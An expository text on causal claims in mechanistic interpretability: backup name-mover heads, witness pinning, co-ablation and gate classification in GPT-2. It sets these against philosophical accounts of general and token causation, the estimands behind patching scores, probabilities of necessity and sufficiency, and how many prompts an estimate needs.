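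The second Halpern–Pearl condition calls for noising a component while pinning a set *W* of later components. Nobody knows in advance which ones to pin, so one approach is to sample many sets and average the effects. In the toy network, noising *P* has an effect of 1 if *B* is free and 3 if *B* is pinned, for an average of 2. Noising *B* has an effect of 0 either way.

In the indirect-object circuit, the backup name movers scored higher than the primary name movers when heads were scored alone (0.74 against 0.14). Adding witnesses reversed the order, with the primary heads at 1.16 and the backup heads at 0.60.

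These scores average over witness sets and then over many prompt pairs, and they measure a change in the logit difference rather than whether the answer changed. They support the general claim that, on prompts of this type, the name movers have more effect than the backups once part of the network's compensation is blocked. They don't show that the name movers caused the answer on the Mary prompt. Under the definition the scores borrow from, a single witness is enough to show that, but it has to be a witness for that prompt, and another prompt in the same set might not have one.

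Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also built a method for finding whole circuits. It samples sets of heads, patches each set, and adjusts the sampling towards sets with large effects, starting with large sets and narrowing down. They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and graded the circuits on three measures:

- *Faithfulness* is how much of the behaviour survives when the researchers patch everything outside the circuit.
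- *Kill* is how much of it disappears when they patch the circuit itself.
- *Net* is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

With one setting per model, the method did about as well as ranking heads by their individual noising effects, but it ran several times faster on the largest model. The method scored 0.65 on kill, 0.59 on faithfulness and 0.48 on net, and the ranking scored 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47.

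Pinning witnesses contributed little to this. Pinning every eligible later head lowered all three scores (net, kill and faithfulness) on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. The drops on GPT-2 and Llama were about half a standard deviation of the statistical estimate, while those on Qwen3 were larger, at 1.8 standard deviations for kill and 2.5 for faithfulness. The best single setting for each model pinned no witnesses.

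Sampling sets of components already captures some of what pinning would reveal. If a name mover and its backup are in the same patched set, their joint effect is visible without pinning. The scoring method probably matters too. Kill removes the circuit and lets every other component respond freely, so a circuit scores well only if it includes the backups along with the primary heads. Pinning favours components that are causes in the intact run, and these are not necessarily the ones to remove to disable a behaviour.

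### Looking for backups and classifying gates

Gong and colleagues address the same problem with conditional co-ablation, which starts from a known part of the circuit, such as the three name movers, called the primary set. They measure how much ablating another head changes the output, first with the primary set present and then with it removed. The head's score is the increase in that change. The method takes two extra runs per candidate head and doesn't require knowing the right answer, because it measures change across the model's whole output distribution.

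Identifying a backup component provably requires a second condition, such as one in which other heads have been removed. In the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score computed from these can distinguish them. The increase in a candidate's ablation effect after the other heads are removed does distinguish them. This increase is the sum of all interactions between the candidate and the removed heads, including those that involve several removed heads at once.

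On GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight documented backup heads, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random guessing would score 0.5. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the three name movers, gave only about 0.40, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general. The 0.941 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads for their effect after the same three name movers were removed. The method and the list it was scored against therefore rest on nearly the same measurement.

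Tests without such an answer key gave weaker support. The score had the same direction as a separate freezing measurement in 11 of 12 cases, which covered four types of circuit component, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method selected improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did. In three of the eight, however, adding the next-strongest heads of the same type worked better than adding the selected heads.

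Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising together to classify the connections that feed into a component by how its inputs combine. Their method needs no primary set. A receiver with two inputs, *A* and *C*, both on in the clean run and off in the contrast run, illustrates why both noising and denoising are informative. The table shows the effect of patching *A* alone.

| Gate | Rule | Noising effect of *A* | Denoising effect of *A* | Interaction |
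|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 if both are on | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| OR | 3 if either is on | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| ADDER | 2 for *A* plus 1 for *C* | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An analysis of the indirect-object circuit found that the inputs to an AND gate almost always come from heads with different functions. OR gates usually link functions in nearby layers. ADDER gates span the longest distances and often involve MLPs, combining computations from shallow and deeper layers. The short reach of the OR gates is consistent with heads duplicating one another's work, as the name movers and their backups do, all of which are in layers 9 to 11.

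Co-ablation assumes that the researcher knows the main route, and it finds the components that matter more once that route is removed, whether they are dormant backups or active duplicates. Gate classification assumes that every combination of inputs resembles one of three patterns. The toy backup fits none of these patterns because it switches on when the signal is present and the main component is absent.

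Inferring a gate from a single component's two effects can also be misleading for real heads. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, the induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, which would suggest AND gates in both cases. But ablating an S-inhibition head changes their effects in opposite directions. The induction heads need the S-inhibition heads in order to help, so they matter less, as one would expect of consecutive links in a chain. The negative name movers become less harmful. Without head 8.6, the damage that 10.7 does falls from 1.25 to 0.62.

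## General causation and what causal generalisations mean

The harm that head 10.7 does depends on whether head 8.6 is working, so a general claim about head 10.7 has to cover cases in which its effect differs. Philosophers have argued over the same problem using a more familiar sentence, "Smoking causes lung cancer". Most smokers never develop the disease, and the risk that smoking adds varies from person to person. The sentence is still true, and there are at least five accounts of what it means:

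- *Some cases*: at least one person's smoking caused that person's lung cancer.
- *Average*: smoking raises the probability of lung cancer on average across a population.
- *Every context*: smoking raises the probability of lung cancer whatever other factors are present. Philosophers call this requirement contextual unanimity.
- *Capacity*: smoking has a stable power to produce lung cancer, which it keeps even where something else masks the result.
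- *Normal cases*: smoking produces lung cancer in normal or characteristic cases, and exceptions don't refute the claim.

### From single cases to averages

The some-cases reading is the simplest way to build general claims out of singular ones, a project that David Lewis and Paul Humphreys had suggested. Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*, argues that this reading is both too weak and too strong. Jim Fixx's last run killed him, but we don't conclude that jogging causes death, so one case is not enough to make a general claim true. A general claim can also be true without any cases. "Eating one kilogram of uranium-235 causes death" is true because of how human bodies and nuclear chain reactions work, although nobody has died that way. Sentences such as "Every year, smoking causes thousands of cases of lung cancer" do count single cases, but they describe how often something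 happens.

Patrick Suppes instead defined causation in terms of probability, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1970). An event is a "prima facie" cause of a later event if it makes the later one more probable, and a genuine cause if, in addition, no factor preceding it explains the correlation away. Weinberger (2025), in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, illustrates the distinction with strong Belgian beer, which makes a person happy tonight and gives them a headache tomorrow. Happiness tonight therefore raises the probability of a headache tomorrow, but among people who drank the beer, happiness makes no difference to that probability, so it is not a genuine cause of the headache.

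A genuine cause can also fail to raise the probability of its effect. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright, 1979) gives an example in which smoking causes heart disease, but smokers also tend to exercise, which prevents it. These invented figures for 2,000 people show how this can happen.

| | Exercise | Don't exercise | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 10% of 900 have heart disease | 40% of 100 | 13% |
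| Non-smokers | 5% of 100 | 30% of 900 | 27.5% |

Smoking raises the risk in both groups, yet smokers as a whole have less heart disease. Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox.

On Cartwright's account, *C* causes *E* if and only if *C* raises the probability of *E* in every situation that is otherwise causally homogeneous, meaning that all the other causes and preventives of *E* are fixed. Factors that *C* itself brings about are not fixed, because fixing the steps between smoking and heart disease, for example, would hide the effect that smoking has through them. The word "cause" appears on both sides of this condition, so it doesn't define causation in other terms, but it does limit which causal claims are consistent with which probabilities.

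### Every context or a fair sample

Ellery Eells adopted the same requirement in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991). Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker version, in which a cause must raise the probability of its effect in at least one context and lower it in none.

John Dupré attacked the requirement in 1984 by imagining a rare gene that makes smoking lower its carrier's risk of lung cancer. There would then be a context in which smoking prevents the disease, and under contextual unanimity it would be false that smoking causes lung cancer. It seems unlikely that anyone would abandon the claim on discovering such a gene. Dupré, who defended this argument against Eells in *Probabilistic causality* (1990), proposed looking at a fair sample, in which each background context *B* is as common as it is in the whole population. *C* then causes *E* if

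Σ P(*E* | *C*, *B*) × P(*B*) > Σ P(*E* | not-*C*, *B*) × P(*B*),

where the sum runs over all the contexts. In the table above, half of the 2,000 people exercise. The left side is therefore 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, and the right side is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Smoking comes out as a cause, as it should.

The average reading has its own counterexample. If the gene that makes smoking protective became common enough, the average effect of smoking would reach zero and "Smoking causes lung cancer" would become false, although smoking would be exactly as dangerous as before for everyone without the gene. Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" and preferred to name the population. On his account, smoking would be a mixed cause of lung cancer among people in general, a positive cause among people without the gene, and a negative cause among people with it.

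This dispute is partly about purposes. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, reads Dupré as interested in averages because policymakers need them, and Eells as interested in causal laws, which shouldn't depend on how common a gene is. Because the two agree on which factors matter to the disease, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* (2010) treats their dispute as one about how to use the word "cause". Eells used the difference between the two sides of Dupré's inequality to measure a cause's average strength.

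Contextual unanimity also has trouble with ordinary interactions. Striking a match lights it only if oxygen is present, so on a strict version striking matches does not cause them to light. In Cartwright's example, swallowing acid can kill, and so can swallowing alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. She concludes that there are three causal truths, one for acid without alkali, one for alkali without acid, and one for the combination. Eells would divide the population instead. Either way, "Swallowing acid causes death" must be replaced by a longer sentence that states its conditions.

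### Capacities and normal cases

In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright offered a way to keep short generalisations such as "Aspirin relieves headaches". On her account, the sentence ascribes a capacity to aspirin, a relatively stable power that it carries from one situation to another. The claim can be true even if a particular tablet fails or something else in the situation counteracts it. In the example of the rare gene, smoking would still have the capacity to cause lung cancer.

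The acid is a hard case for this reading too. If alkali neutralises it, we can say that the acid kept its capacity to kill and the alkali prevented that capacity from showing. We can equally say that acid is deadly only without alkali, so its power was never stable. Both descriptions fit the same outcomes, and it isn't clear what further observation would decide between them. Capacities may also not be needed at all. Hoefer (2003), in *Humean Effective Strategies*, argues that mechanisms can explain why some strategies work without treating capacities as a basic feature of the world.

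The normal-cases reading comes from work on generics, which are sentences such as "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". That sentence is true even though most mosquitoes don't carry the virus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a view on which type causal claims are generics about token causes. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" would then mean that episodes of drowsy driving generally cause crashes, in a loose sense of "generally" that allows the claim to be true even if most episodes cause no crash.

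If "normal" means "usual", this reading makes "Smoking causes lung cancer" false, because most smokers don't develop lung cancer. Hitchcock raises this point against John Carroll, whose theory required the effect to be frequent. If a rare but characteristic harm is enough, the smoking claim is true, but the reading then has to explain why "Jogging causes death" isn't also true. The likely explanation is that jogging doesn't raise the overall risk of death, which relies on probabilities again.

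### Birth-control pills and thrombosis

In 1976, Germund Hesslow gave a counterexample to the idea that causes always raise the probability of their effects. Birth-control pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot, through a chemical they put in the blood. But pregnancy also causes thrombosis, and the pills prevent pregnancy, so taking them may not raise the overall probability of thrombosis.

Suppose that each year 1 woman in 10,000 develops thrombosis for unrelated reasons, that the pills add 2 cases per 10,000 directly, and that pregnancy adds 10 per 10,000 pregnant women. Suppose also that 21% of women become pregnant without the pills and 1% with them. These figures are invented so that the two routes cancel:

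- without the pills: 1 + 0.21 × 10 = 3.1 cases per 10,000
- with the pills: 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 3.1 cases per 10,000

Hitchcock (2001) distinguishes the pills' net effect from their component effects along each route. Here the net effect is zero, because the pills lead to 2 extra cases through the blood chemical and 2 fewer through pregnancy. Whether the pills cause thrombosis depends on which of the five readings is used.

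| Reading | Do the pills cause thrombosis? |
|---|---|
| Some cases | Yes. About 2 women in 10,000 on the pills develop it because of them. |
| Average | No, in this population. Yes, among women who could not conceive anyway, whose risk rises from 1 to 3. |
| Every context | No. If some of these women could not conceive, the pills raise their risk, so they must lower someone else's for the average to stay the same. |
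| Capacity | Yes. The pills also have a capacity to prevent it. |
| Normal cases | No, if "normal" means "usual". Yes, if a rare characteristic harm is enough. |

All five answers are compatible with the same facts about the same women, so even someone who knew every figure would have to choose a reading before they could say whether "The pills cause thrombosis" is true.

### The squirrel's kick

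In an example that goes back to Deborah Rosen, a golf ball is rolling towards the cup when a squirrel kicks it. The ball ricochets off several obstacles and drops into the hole. The kick caused the ball to go in, although kicks of that kind make a ball less likely to go in and generally prevent it.

The definition of actual cause explains, without using probabilities, why this particular kick counts as a cause of the ball going in, so it doesn't matter how kicks usually turn out. If the ball would otherwise have missed, the kick is a but-for cause. If the ball would have gone in anyway, the kick preempted its original path, and the outcome depends on the kick once we hold fixed that the ball never arrived by that path.

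In *Two Concepts of Cause*, Sober (1984) concluded that general causation, which he called property causation, and token causation are different relations. He developed the point in his half of *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (Sober and Papineau, 1986). Smoking can be a positive causal factor for heart attacks in a population where nobody smokes, but Harry's smoking can't have caused his heart attack unless he smoked and had one. Even if both happened, something else may have caused the attack. Smoking might also have caused Harry's heart attack even if it had no single role in the population because it protected some people and harmed others.

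Sober also compares the golf ball with a poison oak plant that Cartwright describes. She sprays it with a defoliant that kills 90% of plants, but it survives. The spraying lowered the plant's chance of survival, just as the kick lowered the ball's chance of going in. But nobody would say that the spraying caused the plant to survive, whereas the kick did cause the ball to go in. If two cases can have the same probabilities but differ in what caused what, probabilities alone cannot define token causation. Eells agreed that token and general causation are separate, and held that very little about either can be inferred from the other.

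Sober also thought that token causation is transitive and property causation isn't. In Hitchcock's example of property causation, access to contraception might increase sexual activity, and sexual activity causes pregnancy, yet access doesn't cause pregnancy. With his illustrative figures, access lowers the probability of pregnancy from 0.176 to 0.09, because it makes contraceptive use more common. But the hiker who ducks the boulder shows that dependence between particular events isn't transitive either, so this difference between token and property causation is doubtful.

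### Hitchcock's reply

Hitchcock thinks such examples prove less than they seem to. In a story by I. J. Good, Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff with a 90% chance of killing Sherlock Holmes. Watson, who can't see Holmes, gets there first and pushes the boulder in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%. The boulder kills Holmes anyway. Watson's push caused the death even though pushes of that kind prevent deaths.

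The two claims about Watson seem to conflict because they assume different alternatives. Watson's push raised the chance that Holmes would die compared with nobody pushing the boulder, but lowered it compared with Moriarty pushing it. We can make both comparisons about the particular push, since we can also say that Holmes died despite what Watson did, and we can make both about kinds of push. The story therefore gives no reason to posit two causal relations.

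The same idea explains Cartwright's poison oak example, which has no obvious alternative on which the plant was less likely to survive. If we add one by supposing that the gardener rejected a 99% effective spray as too expensive, it becomes natural to say that using the 90% effective spray caused the plant to survive.

Hitchcock's reply works better for Watson than for the squirrel. The obvious alternative to the kick is no kick, and the ball was less likely to go in the hole with the kick than without it. The kick did make the ball more likely to go in than if it had been lying still on the grass, but the story doesn't suggest that comparison. Explaining why the kick counts as a cause seems to require referring to the particular path the ball took, as the definition of actual cause does.

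Eells tried to account for the path from cause to effect in his theory of token causation by tracking how the probability of the effect changes over time. On this theory, Watson's push caused Holmes's death if the boulder teetered towards Holmes just after the push, because the probability of death then rose sharply. The push did not cause the death if the boulder first fell away from Holmes and killed him by a fluke. Hitchcock objects that we ordinarily judge Watson's case without knowing this detail, although that judgement was the reason for separating token from general causation.

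There may also be more than one distinction to draw. Another of Hitchcock's 2001 papers separates actual causes from causal tendencies, and wide claims from narrow ones. Jakob (2006), in *Hitchcock's (2001) treatment of singular and general causation*, criticises the paper for multiplying concepts unnecessarily, but "Smoking raises David's risk of lung cancer" shows why one might want both distinctions. The claim is about one person, but it describes a tendency and would be true even if he never fell ill.

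### Whether singular causes need laws

If the two kinds of claim are distinct, one might still depend on the other. David Hume and Donald Davidson held that singular causal claims are true only because of general facts. The reasoning can run like this:

1. To say that one event caused another is to say more than that the second followed the first.
2. Nothing in the two events taken alone supplies the difference.
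3. A regularity or law that covers both events does supply it.
4. So one event causes another only if some law covers them.

For Hume the law was a regularity without exceptions. Davidson added that we need not know the law, or be able to state it in the words we used for the events. Michael Scriven described someone who reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. Reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally stain carpets, but Davidson can answer that a law covers the event under some other description, perhaps one giving the arm's speed and the bottle's position. This preserves the principle, but the law may then apply to hardly anything else.

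In her inaugural lecture at Cambridge, Elizabeth Anscombe questioned the principle that "this caused that" implies "always when this, then that", which philosophers had assumed without argument. If some events are undetermined, David's smoking could have caused his cancer even though no law without exceptions connects the two.

A follower of Hume can fall back on statistical laws and say that David's smoking caused his cancer if and only if he smoked, he developed cancer, and smoking causes cancer. But Harry's heart attack is a counterexample, since he may have smoked and had an attack from some other cause. Another problem, which Hitchcock mentions, is that if smoking causes heart attacks and exercise prevents them, a smoker who exercises falls under two opposing statistical laws.

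Sober gives general facts a more modest role, as evidence. His Connecting Principle holds that a stronger general causal relation gives more support to the hypothesis that the relation operated in a given case. Suppose Harry had a heart attack, and the only two factors are that he smoked and ate a lot of cholesterol. Smoking is the better-supported cause if smokers with low cholesterol have more heart attacks than non-smokers with high cholesterol. We should assess the strength of each factor in the narrowest population we know Harry belongs to. This seems right as a rule for guessing, though the favoured factor may have been preempted.

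Cartwright denies Hume's principle for a different reason. She thinks there are causal laws and that regularities cannot replace them. College teachers who bought life insurance from one company lived longer on average than other insured people. Buying a policy would not have lengthened anyone's life, though giving up smoking would. Telling effective strategies from ineffective ones requires holding the right factors fixed. When critics accused the University of California at Berkeley of rejecting women unfairly, the gap mostly disappeared once researchers compared applicants to the same department. That was a defence because the choice of department affects rejection. Skill at roller skating does not, so the university could not have defended itself by showing that the gap disappeared when applicants were grouped by that skill.

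Choosing which factors to hold fixed may even require facts about singular causes. Cartwright's 1979 condition leaves out any factor that *C* might cause, even on occasions when something else caused it. She called this too strong, but saw no remedy other than bringing in singular causal facts, which she had accepted by 1989. To test whether birth control pills cause thrombosis, for example, one would group women by whether they would have become pregnant without the pills, which requires knowing what the pills did in each woman's case. On this account, the probabilities that support a general causal claim depend on singular causal facts.

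### Whether general claims are about single cases

Daniel Hausman goes further in the same direction. Hausman (2005), in *Causal Relata*, asks whether causes are tokens, types or variables, against the common view that two kinds of claim must describe two kinds of relation. His argument appears in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, a chapter of his 1998 book:

1. Causes and effects are events.
2. Types, properties and variables are not events.
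3. So either they stand in some other relation, or claims about them are true because of causal relations between events.
4. The second option is correct, and general causal claims are generalisations about token causes.

Causal claims can also relate variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "The drought caused the famine" from "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows", which relates two quantities and doesn't mention any particular amount of water. Influence can be particular, as with my plant, or general, as with plants of that kind. Theories of token causation that use causal models, including Halpern and Pearl's, mostly take the models to describe influence between particular variables. For example, the equations for Suzy's rock describe one throw at one bottle.

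The uranium example is the standard objection to Hausman's fourth premise. Singular claims entail that the events happened, and general ones don't, so Hitchcock argues that general claims can't be generalisations about singular ones. He admits that this argument is not conclusive, because a generalisation can be about what would happen. "Anyone who ate a kilogram of uranium-235 would die of it" doesn't require any actual cases. But something must then determine what would happen in cases that never occur. A defender of laws will say that laws do, and then general facts again seem to be what makes the general claim true. The dispute over reduction depends largely on what determines these hypothetical cases.

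Hitchcock's own proposal treats actual and general causation in parallel. If every flip of a coin has the same probability of landing tails, we can speak of the probability of tails without specifying a flip. Similarly, one function gives David's probability of lung cancer for each amount he might smoke, and another gives Mary's. If people who are alike in all other relevant factors have the same function, we can speak of what smoking does without naming anyone. If David and Mary were alike in those factors but their functions differed wildly, smoking could still have caused each one's cancer, but there would be no general fact about smoking for either case to depend on.

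### Invariance under intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward proposes that, roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probability of its values, in some background circumstances. A generalisation is useful for explanation to the extent that it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under a range of such interventions. This account does not require a causal generalisation to be either an exceptionless law or a bare average.

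A spring's pull, for example, is proportional to how far someone stretches it, up to the point where the metal deforms. The relation has exceptions, so it is not a law in Hume's sense, but within its range it correctly predicts what would happen if someone stretched the spring further. By contrast, a barometer's reading correlates with storms, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the correlation doesn't hold under intervention.

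This approach also removes the need to classify causes as raising or lowering the probability of their effects. As Hitchcock points out, smoking one pack a day raises the risk of cancer compared with smoking none and lowers it compared with smoking two. A generalisation that gives the risk for each amount covers both comparisons. Woodward also doesn't need a single yes-or-no answer to whether Hesslow's pills cause thrombosis. Where the routes cancel, the pills are not a total cause, because starting to take them doesn't change the overall risk, but they are a contributing cause, because taking them would change the risk if a second intervention held pregnancy fixed.

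Weinberger argues that much of the older debate came from the lack of a good account of confounding. Once researchers block every non-causal route between exercise and heart disease, they can measure the effect of exercise, even if it varies between people. Suppose exercise cuts the risk by 0.2 for the quarter of people with a family history of the disease and by 0.1 for the rest. The average cut is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125, which can be estimated correctly from a random sample even if nobody records family history.

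This is a good reason to stop treating interactions as a threat to causal claims, but it doesn't settle what "*C* causes *E*" means, a question that Weinberger largely sets aside. Woodward's minimal condition doesn't settle it either, because almost anything would affect almost anything else under some intervention in some circumstances. Most of the information in a causal claim is therefore in the range of interventions and circumstances it states. A claim about smoking, for example, becomes definite when it names the amounts compared, the people it covers and the conditions under which it would still hold.

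The same choice faces anyone who writes "Head 9.9 raises the score of the right name", which could mean any of the following:

- *Some cases*: on at least one prompt, head 9.9's output caused the right name to score higher.
- *Average*: across a stated prompt population, head 9.9's output raises the right name's score on average.
- *Every context*: head 9.9's output raises the right name's score on every kind of prompt in that population, whatever the other components are doing.
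- *Capacity*: head 9.9 has a stable power to raise the right name's score, which it keeps on prompts where other components cancel the result.
- *Normal cases*: head 9.9's output raises the right name's score on normal prompts, and the occasional prompt where it doesn't is no counterexample.

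## Averages and proportions over many prompts

Researchers usually report evidence for the average reading, one of the five. They patch a head on hundreds of prompts and publish a single number. What that number estimates depends on which prompts the claim covers and which intervention the researcher makes on them.

### What a patching score estimates

Asiaee writes all such quantities in one form. Let *D* be a distribution over prompts, Π a distribution over interventions, and *Y*(*X*, *I*) a score between 0 and 1 from running prompt *X* under intervention *I*. The estimand, meaning the quantity that the experiment tries to estimate, is the expected score:

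θ = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)], with *X* drawn from *D* and *I* drawn from Π

For a denoising patch, *X* is a clean prompt together with its contrast prompt, and the score is a normalised recovery. If *g* is the logit difference in each run,

Δ(*X*, *I*) = clip( [*g*(patched) − *g*(contrast)] / [*g*(clean) − *g*(contrast)] )
μ = E[Δ(*X*, *I*)]

where "clip" keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the researcher always restores head 9.9, Π puts all its weight on that one patch, and μ is the average recovery over prompt pairs.

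The contrast prompts belong to *D*, so changing them changes the estimand even if the clean prompts stay the same. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the contrast input largely defines the task. For example, if the contrast input replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes preferring the right name to a random name.

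The choice of Π can matter as much. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a copy that keeps only 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some units' activations for their activations on another image and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed in 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures correctly estimate the copy's fidelity, but under different interventions.

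Even with the prompts and patches fixed, averaging before dividing estimates a different quantity from averaging after. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that computing the percentage on each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher figures. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.05, or about 98%. The ratios for the two prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right name can dominate the average of the ratios, and some prompts in the study had percentages in the tens of thousands.

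### Three heads with the same recovery score

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompt pairs, and the logit difference is 2 on every clean prompt and −2 on every contrast prompt. Three invented heads have the effects below. To keep the example simple, each head has the same effect whether the researcher noises or denoises it, so there are no interaction effects.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
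| Effect on prompts 1–50 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on prompts 51–100 | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |
| Mean effect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean clipped recovery | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Prompts on which the head is a but-for cause of the right answer | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A and B have the same mean effect. C's mean effect is zero, although C changes the logit difference by 3 on every prompt. With clipping, all three heads have the same mean effect, because the prompts on which C does harm count as 0.

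The last row counts the model as right if its logit difference is above zero. Noising A lowers the difference from 2 to 0.5, which never changes the answer, so A is never a but-for cause of it. Noising B or C lowers the difference to −1 on the first fifty prompts, which does change the answer. A head can therefore have a steady average effect and not be a but-for cause of any answer, while another head with no average effect can be a but-for cause of half of them.

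The three heads also satisfy different readings of the claim "This head raises the logit difference".

| Reading | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every context | Yes, as far as tested | No | No |
| Capacity | Supported | Undecided | Undecided |
| Normal cases | Yes | Depends on which prompts are normal | Depends on which prompts are normal |

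B would pass Skyrms's weaker version of the every-context reading, since it helps on some prompts and harms on none. A passes the every-context reading only provisionally, because that reading also covers what A does when other components change, and these runs didn't change any other components.

The scores are not enough to determine whether the capacity reading is true of B or C. On the last fifty prompts, another component may be cancelling B's effect, or B may not respond to such prompts. C might copy whichever name comes first in the sentence, which would help when that name is the right answer and hurt when it isn't. In that case, a researcher who saw only C's mean of zero would discard a head that does the same thing on every prompt.

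The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of them resembled the first fifty, B's mean would rise to 2.4 and C's to 1.8, while A's stayed at 1.5. C would then pass the average reading with no change to the network. Dupré's protective gene raises the same problem, and Eells's remedy of naming the population works here too. The claim becomes that C raises the logit difference on the first kind of prompt and lowers it on the second. The mix matters for the real circuit as well. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit reproduces more of the model's logit difference when the right name comes second in the opening clause than when it comes first.

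### How much real effects vary

Most published scores don't show which of these patterns produced them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of patching each edge between two components on each prompt, for two tasks in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. Head A's standard deviation is zero and head B's equals its mean, so a typical real edge falls between them. If the effects followed a bell curve, an edge with a mean effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would have an effect between about 0 and 2 on 95% of prompts.

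Circuit searches rarely compute exact effects, because a large model has too many edges. They use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each activation) without running the patch. With the basic version of this method, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often larger than its mean.

Counting prompts can show how widely an average result holds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads does less damage on average than ablating the 26 heads of the circuit. They also report that this was true on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result fails on about one pair in seven. The average measures how much the damage differs, but not how often the result holds.

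### Counting necessary and sufficient causes

The proportion of prompts on which a component is a but-for cause is closely related to quantities that Judea Pearl defined for cases such as drugs and recoveries. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) describes these quantities. Let *x* mean that the candidate cause is present, *x*′ that it is absent, and *y* that the effect occurs.

- The **probability of necessity** is the probability that *y* would not have occurred under *x*′, given that *x* and *y* did occur.
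- The **probability of sufficiency** is the probability that *y* would have occurred under *x*, given that neither *x* nor *y* did occur.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency** is the probability that *y* would occur under *x* and would not occur under *x*′.

A medical researcher sees each patient either with a drug or without it. Suppose 60% of patients in a randomised trial recover with the drug and 40% recover without it. The drug may help 20 patients in every 100, while 40 would recover anyway and 40 would not recover either way. Or it may help 60 and harm the other 40, who would have recovered without it. Both cases would produce the same trial results, however many patients take part. Among people who took the drug, it was necessary for a third of the recoveries in the first case and all of them in the second.

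Tian and Pearl prove that such data confine the probability of necessity to a range that no method can narrow without further assumptions. In a randomised trial the lower limit is 1 − 1/*RR*, where *RR* is the recovery rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. Here *RR* is 1.5, so the lower limit is one third. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, because the probability of necessity must then exceed one half. If the drug never prevents a recovery, an assumption called monotonicity, only the first story remains and the probability is exactly one third. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the range by using partial knowledge of how other variables fit into the causal structure.

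In a deterministic network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the patch, so these probabilities become counts:

1. For necessity, take the clean prompts on which the model prefers the right name, noise the component on each, and count the share on which the preference disappears.
2. For sufficiency, take the contrast prompts on which the model doesn't prefer that name, denoise the component on each, and count the share on which the preference appears.

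Heads B and C score one half on both, and A scores zero on both. The researcher doesn't have to assume monotonicity, because they can check whether noising ever turns a wrong answer into a right one. The assumption would be risky for real heads, since noising head 9.6 raises the average logit difference.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tests a model that processes images and text on questions about capital cities, and reports the share of examples that pass a necessity test, the share that pass a sufficiency test, and the share that pass both. The necessity test checks whether replacing the chosen components disrupts the answer, and the sufficiency test checks whether restoring them recovers a correct answer.

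A probability of necessity counts but-for causes, so it can miss actual causes. In the toy backup network, noising the main component *P* leaves the output above zero on every clean prompt, so *P*'s probability of necessity is 0. Its probability of sufficiency is 1. *P* is also an actual cause on every clean prompt, because the output depends on *P* when the backup is held at its clean value. To count actual causes, a researcher has to look for a witness on each prompt. If the search tries only some witness sets, the resulting proportion is a lower bound.

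### How many prompts are enough

A count is exact for the prompts that the researcher ran, but a claim about a wider population also has sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee uses, gives a safe number of independent prompts for any score that lies between 0 and 1. To estimate the mean to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

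For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 prompts. For a margin of 0.01, it is 18,445. The same numbers apply to proportions, since a proportion is the mean of scores that are all 0 or 1. They don't apply to raw logit differences, which have no fixed limits. This is one reason to clip them, despite what clipping hides about head C.

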